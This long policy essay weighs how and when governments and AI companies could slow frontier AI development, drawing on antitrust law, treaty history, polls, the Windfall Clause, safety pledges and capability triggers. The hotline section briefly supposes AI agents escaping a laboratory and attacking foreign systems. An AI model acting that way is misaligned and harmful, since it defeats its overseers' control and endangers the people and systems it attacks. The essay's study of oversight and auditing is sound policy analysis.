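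Legislators could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when, according to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". One of his November proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to develop the next one, fits that description because it would mostly affect companies that have automated much of their research, and few startups have.

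Whether a limit protects the leader depends on how legislators write it. Suppose a leader at 120 points and a follower at 110 could each gain 10 points a year. If the law lets each company gain only 4 points a year, the leader stays 10 points ahead while the law lasts. If the law instead caps every company at 124 points this year, the leader gains 4, the follower gains 10, and the gap shrinks to 4. Both laws slow the frontier equally, but only the first protects the leader. Critics can therefore look for capture in the text of a proposal without guessing at anyone's motives.

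Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

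Amodei's November essay calls for legal limits and for government power to block training or releases. Those measures would supply the penalties Karpf says are missing, but would not make the evaluators financially independent. A levy on the companies could do that if a public agency collected and spent the money.

The problem is worse for early rules because, early on, most of the people who understand a new technology work for the companies that make it. A government can rely on those companies or first hire and train its own experts, which adds to the lead time. If it relies on the companies, their reputation becomes part of the debate over the rules. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington. Even people who want regulation may not want those leaders to shape it. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate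 AI* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The antitrust suit and the argument over an exemption

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the employees' joint statement from July as an early sign of coordination.

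The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors to slow down, which they call a "shortcut". They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In Schmidt's terms, their complaint is mainly about throughput. They will have to prove that an agreement exists, which may be difficult if their main evidence is an essay and several short replies on social media.

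Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

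Other critics doubted the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. A moat, in business, is whatever keeps competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks.

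Those who favor coordination reply that the uncertainty already prevents useful work. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers cannot confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, even about security. CEI, a free-market research group, points out that in the last weeks of the Biden administration the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them. Lawfare suggests new guidance or a legal safe harbor, perhaps modeled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

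These proposals fit shared safety research better than an agreement to slow development. Customers lose little or nothing when researchers at two companies exchange a method for detecting deception, but they lose some competition when the companies agree to release better models later, whatever the motive. The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

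One antitrust expert raised that case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which published anonymous answers to a question about coordinated slowdowns. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one would have accepted an exemption. The answers show how some specialists reason, but they are not a survey of the profession, because the Chamber, a business group, chose the respondents.

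Several respondents suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Companies could ask for one before any emergency, while officials have time to study the details and set limits. If the government set the pace of AI development by law, the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

### The US government's secret testing framework

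Governments can also act early by leaving the public out. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, and they met the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House did not publish the framework. An official said that its being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

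Under the framework, companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials had considered a mandatory 90-day review, according to TNW. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some developers of these models worry that customers will prefer models with the government's approval.

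The secrecy drew criticism from people who disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could see and question it.

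Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products. The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). It then declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

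On October 30, the government withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework and a draft executive order that discusses the legal authority for it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the official grounds, which include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential advice.

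Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published test for hacking ability could help developers train a model to pass it, and 28 of the records name trusted partners whom officials drew from companies' confidential customer lists. These reasons apply much less to the definition of a covered model or the legal basis for the review. The government could have published those and kept the tests secret.

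Secrecy probably saved only a little time. A 60-day public comment period would have doubled the two months officials took, but the framework would still have been ready by October. Much of the speed came from making the scheme voluntary, which required no statute, and from the companies' willingness to join. By working in secret, the government lost the chance to show outsiders that the rules were fair, and nobody outside can check whether the reviews make models safer.

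### What people tell pollsters about slowing AI

A limit that governments would consider early may still have public support. Three polls from 2025 asked about caution in different ways. Gallup conducted one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Another came from the Future of Life Institute, and the British campaign group ControlAI commissioned the third from YouGov. Both of these groups want to restrict superintelligence.

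| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80 percent chose rules, 9 percent chose speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when developers should build superhuman AI | 64 percent said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
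| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Banning the development of AI smarter than humans | 60 percent in favor |

Gallup's result is the most useful of the three, because Gallup mentioned that rules could slow AI development and the sponsor had no obvious interest in a slowdown. Large majorities of both parties chose rules (88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans). But the question combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about their personal information. Gallup also didn't specify how long the delay would be, and some people who would accept a month might refuse five years.

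None of these questions described a real mechanism, including who would enforce it, what it would cost, and the chance that China might not take part. People may also hold an opinion without caring enough to vote on it. Support for a slower pace also does not give AI companies the authority to set one. In the YouGov poll, only 9 percent trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation.

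Opinion also varies between countries. *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center's October 2025 report on 25 countries, found that about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. An international limit could therefore be popular in the country that proposes it and look like an imposition elsewhere, though Pew did not ask about slowing AI and did not survey China.

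All four surveys predate the July 2026 incident, so they count against the idea that the public will accept a limit only after a frightening accident. Elected leaders may be harder to convince. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

### Acceptance that comes after adoption

People sometimes come to accept a rule after living with it. In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charges for driving into the city, which only about a third of residents supported at the time. A narrow majority voted that September to keep the charges, and support rose to about two thirds within a few years. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004. *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (Fong, Hyland and colleagues, 2006) found that support for a total ban in pubs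 rose from 13 to 46 percent among Irish smokers, the people the ban restricted most.

In both cases people could see the results, in emptier streets and cleaner air. An AI limit that prevented a disaster would leave nothing so visible, but it could still produce smaller results that people can check, such as a dangerous flaw that evaluators found during a delay and developers then fixed. The Stockholm vote also gave residents a say they had not had before the trial, so the charges gained input as well as output legitimacy. A legislature could do the same for an emergency AI limit by holding a vote on it after a fixed period.

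Covid-19 restrictions also had strong support at first. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) compared people in 15 Western European countries who answered a survey just before a lockdown began with those who answered just after. The second group had more trust in government and were more satisfied with democracy. *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Schraff, 2021) attributes a similar rise in trust in the Netherlands to alarm at the growing number of infections, not to the lockdown itself. If Schraff is right, a government that restricts AI before people are alarmed should not expect the same rise in trust.

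An early restriction can win approval when people can compare results, as they could in New Zealand during the Covid-19 pandemic. The country locked down in March 2020, before anyone there had died of the disease. New Zealanders could see far more deaths in countries that had waited, and in October they gave the governing Labour Party half the vote. People could not make that comparison under a worldwide limit on AI, because every country would be subject to it.

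Support did not last everywhere. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed more than 49,000 people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. Fatigue grew over time and as restrictions became stricter, and people who felt it were more likely to support protests and believe conspiracy theories. Even in New Zealand, protesters against vaccine mandates occupied the grounds of parliament for three weeks in early 2022. This evidence suggests that long and strict restrictions provoke a backlash, but it does not show that early restrictions provoke more backlash than late ones.

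Compulsion can add to the resentment. Schmelz (2021), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, asked 4,799 Germans about measures such as vaccination and a contact-tracing app. They were less willing to go along with the measures if the government enforced them, especially if they distrusted the government. This probably applies less to AI developers, who say they would slow down if someone could force their rivals to slow down too.

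A backlash can also weaken the institutions a government would need in a later emergency. *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* (Weber and Barry-Jester, 2021) found that at least 26 American states had passed laws permanently limiting officials' authority to protect public health. If an unpopular AI limit led to similar laws, the next government to see a danger would have to regain its legal powers before it could act.

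## Who joins early and who joins late

A limit that survives a public backlash can still fail if developers never join it, join and ignore it, or leave. *Signing* means accepting an obligation, *complying* means doing what it requires, and *staying* means continuing to comply once that has become a disadvantage. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, hid work on plutonium from inspectors, and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Someone judging the treaty in 1990 by its number of members would have counted North Korea as a success.

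Early adoption gives members more time to leave. If 10 percent of the remaining members quit each year, a limit adopted two years before the dangerous stretch of development would still have 81 percent of its members when that stretch begins, while one adopted six years before would have 53 percent. The earlier limit would need about one and a half times as many signatories to have as many members left.

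### Agreement before anyone knows who will win

Brennan and Buchanan's argument that uncertainty makes rules fairer also suggests that more parties will accept them. Behind what they called a *veil of uncertainty*, people know who they are but cannot tell how a rule will affect them over the years it lasts. John Rawls's veil of ignorance is instead a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they are. Oran Young applied Brennan and Buchanan's idea to treaties in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), arguing that governments rarely know enough about the future to work out who will gain most, which makes it easier for them to look for terms that everyone can accept.

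Suppose ten companies compete for a prize of 100, and the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that destroys the prize. Under a proposed rule, the winner would keep half and divide the other half equally among the nine losers. With less to gain from winning, the companies would take fewer risks, and the chance of disaster would fall to 10 percent.

| A company's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Expected profit without the rule | Expected profit with the rule |
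|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8 | 9 |
| 60 percent | 48 | 29 |

A company accepts the rule if its chance is below 12.5 percent, so ten companies with a 10 percent chance each all sign. If one of them pulls ahead to 60 percent, it refuses, although the other nine now want the rule more than before.

The companies gain from the rule only because it makes disaster less likely. If the risk stayed at 20 percent, ten equal companies would each expect 8 with or without sharing. Uncertainty removes the dispute over who gets what, but the companies must still have something to gain from agreeing.

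Overconfidence can also lead companies to reject the rule. If each of the ten companies believes it has a 20 percent chance of winning, each expects a payoff of 16 without the rule and 13 with it, so they all refuse. These beliefs cannot all be right, since they add up to 200 percent, but people who found AI companies are probably more confident than average.

A late agreement is still possible on terms that suit the leader. A company with a 60 percent chance of winning would accept a rule that let the winner keep at least 88 percent of the prize, if the rule still halved the risk. Assuming that it would halve the risk is generous, because the other companies would have almost as much reason to race if the winner kept nearly everything.

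### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that companies commit to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Companies would make this commitment while such profits are still unlikely. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, and the rate would rise with the company's profits as a share of world output.

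| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $488 billion in all. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that it would owe this sum every year from then on. For a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of such profits, they estimate an expected cost of $649 million in present value, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. At their stated discount rate of 10 percent, the cost would be about $1.1 billion, but a large company could afford that too.

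If the same company waited until 2059 to sign, and its chance of winning had risen to 60 percent by then, the expected cost would be about $2.9 trillion. The higher probability multiplies the cost by 60, and losing 40 years of discounting multiplies it by another 45. A company can therefore become much less willing to sign as the payments get closer, even if its chance of winning stays the same.

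Early signing also has a legal advantage. American courts judge a corporate decision by what managers could have expected when they made it. A promise made early, when it will probably cost the company nothing, is easier to defend to shareholders than one made when the company is close to success.

The veil of uncertainty is a weaker reason to sign the clause than to accept the profit-sharing rule, because a company that signs gets no share of its rivals' profits, except as one of the many beneficiaries of their donations. Uncertainty lowers the expected cost of the promise, but the company needs another motive to make it, such as reputation or conviction. The clause does not limit the speed of development, though it might reduce the pressure to race. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that sharing the money internationally could make countries compete less aggressively for AI's benefits. In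 Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer risks when losing matters less to them.

Getting a company to stick to the clause is a greater problem than getting it to sign, because it would have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars just when it had become extremely powerful. The 1 percent bracket is partly meant to test whether the clause works before the large payments begin. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company might use loopholes or refuse to pay, and that the clause alone probably cannot prevent this.

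### Why early agreements can be hard to reach or achieve little

James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the prospect of a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a cheat has more to lose if cooperation collapses. But it also makes both sides bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Suppose a company can sign an agreement worth 10 a year now, or hold out for a year and get 12 a year. Holding out loses it 10 in the first year and gains it 2 in each later year, so waiting is worthwhile if the agreement will last more than five years after that.

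Fearon's argument weakens part of the case for the veil. A rule that lasts longer has less predictable effects on each party, but it also gives each party more reason to hold out for better terms. The argument applies most strongly to a permanent treaty. If a limit on AI development will matter for only three years, companies have less reason to spend one of those years bargaining.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined a treaty's *depth* as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. A rule requiring companies to test AI models before release would have perfect compliance if every company already did so.

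Deep agreements tempt members to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement and tend to attract fewer members. Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties, such as *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), similarly finds that when no authority can compel states to join, a treaty can keep a large membership only if it achieves little more than its members would have separately.

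An environmental treaty with only a few members can still do a lot of good, because each country's cuts add to the total. AI is different because the fastest developer sets the capability frontier. Suppose several developers each gain 10 capability points a year. In a broad, shallow agreement, all of them slow to 9. In a narrow, deep one, the leaders slow to 4, but an outsider 3 points behind continues at 10 and overtakes them in six months.

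| Total advance of the frontier after | Broad, shallow agreement | Narrow, deep agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 points | 7 points |
| 2 years | 18 points | 17 points |
| 3 years | 27 points | 27 points |
| 4 years | 36 points | 37 points |

The outsider catches up with the leaders after six months, and the frontier then moves at full speed. The narrow agreement delays progress once, by the length of the outsider's lag, while the delay from the broad agreement keeps growing. A small group of leaders could therefore gain a few months by acting early, but for a longer delay it would need the next developers to join before catching up. In this example, the leaders would also have to keep their promise after losing first place, which they probably would not do.

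Once it is clear who is ahead, the leader tends to oppose sharing the benefits. Developers further back tend to oppose a freeze on capabilities, because it would keep them behind. China denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and tested its first bomb the next year.

### Four weapons agreements

Governments have tried to limit several weapons before using them or soon afterwards. The four cases below differ in how much the strongest countries had to give up.

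| Agreement | When it came | Who joined | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons, 1899 | Four years before the Wright brothers flew | Most of the 26 states at the conference, but not Britain | For its five-year term, but several major powers refused to renew it in 1907 |
| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946 | A year after the first use of atomic bombs, when only the United States had them | The Soviet Union refused, so it never became an agreement | It never took effect |
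| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | After five countries had tested nuclear weapons | Almost every state, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Mostly, though North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Protocol on blinding laser weapons, 1995 | After countries had developed the weapons but before armies widely used them | More than 100 states, including the United States, China and Russia | Apparently, with no confirmed large-scale use |

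The balloon declaration is the clearest example of the veil of uncertainty. In 1899 nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon, and nobody knew which country would lead in the air. Russia wanted a permanent ban on bombing from balloons. The American delegate William Crozier persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years by arguing that later inventions might make bombing accurate enough to shorten wars. By 1907 France and Germany had working military airships, and neither signed the renewal. Britain, which had refused to sign in 1899, now did, perhaps because aircraft threatened to make its navy a weaker defense.

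Italy also stayed out of the renewal, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. Uncertainty had helped the ban gather signatures when hardly anyone could do what it prohibited, but the ban lapsed as the technology became useful. This case shows that early signing is possible but gives little reason to expect members to stay.

The Baruch Plan was far more ambitious. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first. At the end of December 1946, the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and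 Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet support, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The plan came early, when only one country had the weapon. But every government already knew who was ahead, so there was no veil of uncertainty. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its program and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Deep distrust between the two countries might have doomed any plan, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole failure to their unequal positions.

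The Non-Proliferation Treaty also preserved an unequal ranking, yet nearly every state joined. As Stafford and Trager point out, it offered laggards something in return. Many of them also had no nuclear program to give up. The initial commitment was not permanent either, because Italy and other states without nuclear weapons resisted an unlimited one. The treaty instead provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long it should continue, and in 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely. Fearon's argument helps explain both steps, since members had less reason to fight over terms they could revisit.

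France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. By then both had large arsenals, which the treaty let them keep because it recognized them as nuclear powers. The countries that never joined included those that most wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. A treaty can therefore have many members and still lack those whose behavior it most needs to change.

The laser protocol is the best case for acting early. In 1995 a Chinese company offered a blinding laser for sale, and the United States canceled its program to develop one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. China joined the protocol in 1998 and the United States in 2009. The protocol has no inspectors, but it also restricts little. It bans lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently, and allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and disable sensors. Its success may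 owe as much to this narrow scope as to its timing.

These cases suggest that early agreement is easiest when the strongest parties give up little, and that it lasts only as long as they still give up little, though four famous cases are not enough to establish a general rule. A ban on using a weapon is also easier to check than a limit on research, because people can see blinded victims and bombed cities but may not see the progress a company makes in private. A strict limit on the pace of AI development resembles the Baruch Plan more than the laser protocol, because it would need intrusive inspections and would restrict something the leading parties badly want.

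### The 2023 and 2024 safety pledges

AI companies have readily signed early promises that required little of them. Seven made voluntary safety commitments to the US government in July 2023, and eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among them. Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the severe risks of its most advanced models, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the model's risks enough. Each would choose its own risk thresholds, which made the promise easier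 to sign but left outsiders without a common standard for judging it.

The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed after Seoul, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published such policies. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. Zhipu, another original signatory, was not among the 12. About 60 percent of the original signatories had therefore kept the commitment to publish, which was the easiest one to check, and the rate was higher among the companies closest to the frontier. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

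Publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it. In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing detailed information on safety testing. Google said it was honoring its commitments, and no authority existed to settle the dispute.

Whether companies stay is also uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to guarantee adequate safeguards before training, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul pledge. It could do this without leaving the Seoul commitments because each signatory writes and revises its own framework. A pledge of this kind can therefore keep all its members while requiring less of them.

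### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Fewer companies signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Both companies develop their own models and had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

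Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the controls.
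4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the accord sets no limit on capability or speed, no penalty for a breach, and no level of risk at which a company must stop. According to the text reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, auditors are to assess whether controls "are operating as intended". If a company intends its controls to catch only the most obvious failures, an auditor could approve them without finding the model safe.

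The accord is shallow by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition, because the signatories already took some of these measures or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so the accord cannot have caused that decision. Outside audits would be a larger change for companies that had not used them before.

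The accord originally had no dates, but in December the six companies agreed on some with a White House task force, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a public timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The dates are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

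These dates will give outsiders their first simple test of compliance. But a company could meet every deadline, including the one for hiring an auditor three months after signing, and still develop AI as fast as it can.

Supporters of shallow agreements can reply that such agreements make deeper ones easier. Amodei calls a version of this the "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when the leading company starts.

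The spread of outside evaluation in 2026 fits this account, since Anthropic committed to it before all six companies endorsed it in the accord. But the July hacking incident and pressure from Washington could also explain the spread. Accepting outside evaluation also doesn't require a company to give up its competitive position, whereas a company that slows down may lose staff and customers to faster rivals. A practice that spreads through competition could therefore be easier to copy than restraint.

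Even limited cooperation between rivals can fall through. *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The agreement would have involved only two companies and models already on sale.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The accord does not bind Chinese developers. The US and Chinese governments have not agreed on a limit, but during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September they agreed to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents. This outcome is consistent with two forecasts. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, judged just before the visit that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t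 count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers neither to expect a slowdown nor to rule one out.

A hotline is easy to accept because neither side has to slow down. If AI agents escaped from a laboratory and attacked systems abroad, a quick explanation could stop the other government from thinking the attack was deliberate. The hotline helps only if governments report such incidents, and a report may reveal how advanced a country's models are and how poorly it controls them. Neither government can use the hotline to check how fast the other's companies are developing AI.

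President Trump said on September 29, Rugaber and colleagues report, that he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" He also said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. A president who believes this has little reason to share the gains from winning, and China, told that second place is worthless, has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it there.

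Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The controls might preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down, and could give Washington something to trade. But if China agreed to a freeze with the controls in place, it would be accepting second place and a continued shortage of chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that countries that are behind are more likely to join if they get something in return. The most obvious offer would be more chips, but China could use them to catch up, so the United States would need reliable verification before it could safely offer them.

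Domestic politics could change what either government is willing to trade. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-October a campaign called Team Human had begun demanding an international agreement to slow AI. Such a campaign could make it harder for American leaders to refuse a deal, but Chinese leaders would still need their own reason to sign one.

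## Agreeing early to act later: triggers, waiting periods and staged limits

Developers readily sign early promises that require little of them, but a limit that prevents a sprint has to require a lot once developers are close to the prize. One solution is to agree early on a limit that restricts little until later. The parties decide in advance what it will prohibit, who will check compliance and who will punish a breach. In the earlier example, a mechanism took 24 months to build. If the parties do 23 months of that work in advance, they need only one month between recognizing the danger and restricting development. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, likewise urged people in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* to build the tools before they need them.

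The parties still have to accept the restriction when it begins to hurt them. Countries readily signed the balloon declaration of 1899 but let it lapse once airships became useful, and an agreement to slow AI development at a later date could lapse similarly.

### Triggers that companies judge for themselves

A *trigger* is a condition agreed in advance that brings a restriction into force once it is met. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI would estimate that chance and decide whether the rival's values qualified. By September 2026 Anthropic looked like the leader, and the two companies were still competing.

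Such a condition tends to be met late, because people who are very unsure about a date rarely give better-than-even odds to any two-year period. AI Futures Project expects smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. Suppose OpenAI expected a rival to succeed in that period, with every date equally likely, and learned only that it had not happened yet. OpenAI would put the chance of success in the next two years above one half only after six years. The rival would have had a 5 in 9 chance of succeeding before then.

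Companies' safety frameworks rely on measured capabilities instead of forecasts. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards the company must have before it goes further. The company usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results.

Measurements can come late too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach the critical level for self-improvement. One is to be a superhuman research agent, which takes judgment to recognize. The other is to produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would produce about three generations of models before meeting the condition.

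Gaps between tests add to the delay. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, takes a month to analyze the results and needs two weeks to wind down training. A dangerous capability that appears just after one round of tests could go unrestricted for four and a half months. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon would slightly more than double in that period, so the company would have to set its trigger at less than half the dangerous level. If automated research halved the doubling time, it would have to set the trigger at less than a quarter of that level.

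Companies can also rewrite their conditions, and they have done so several times:

- In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work.
- In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change.
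- In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security had to withstand, about a week before it released its first model under the stricter protections.
- In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise on safeguards with a weaker one. TIME reported that the new version promises a delay only if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

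Some revision is reasonable, since nobody writing a framework in 2023 could have foreseen the agents of 2026. But a promise that a company can change on its own gives rivals little reassurance, and the temptation to change it grows as the triggering condition gets closer. A company could remain free to improve its tests but require an outside auditor's consent to loosen them.

Anthropic's delay of its next model also depends on its own judgment. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders can see whether training starts in January, but not whether Anthropic's progress justified starting it.

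### Pausing together

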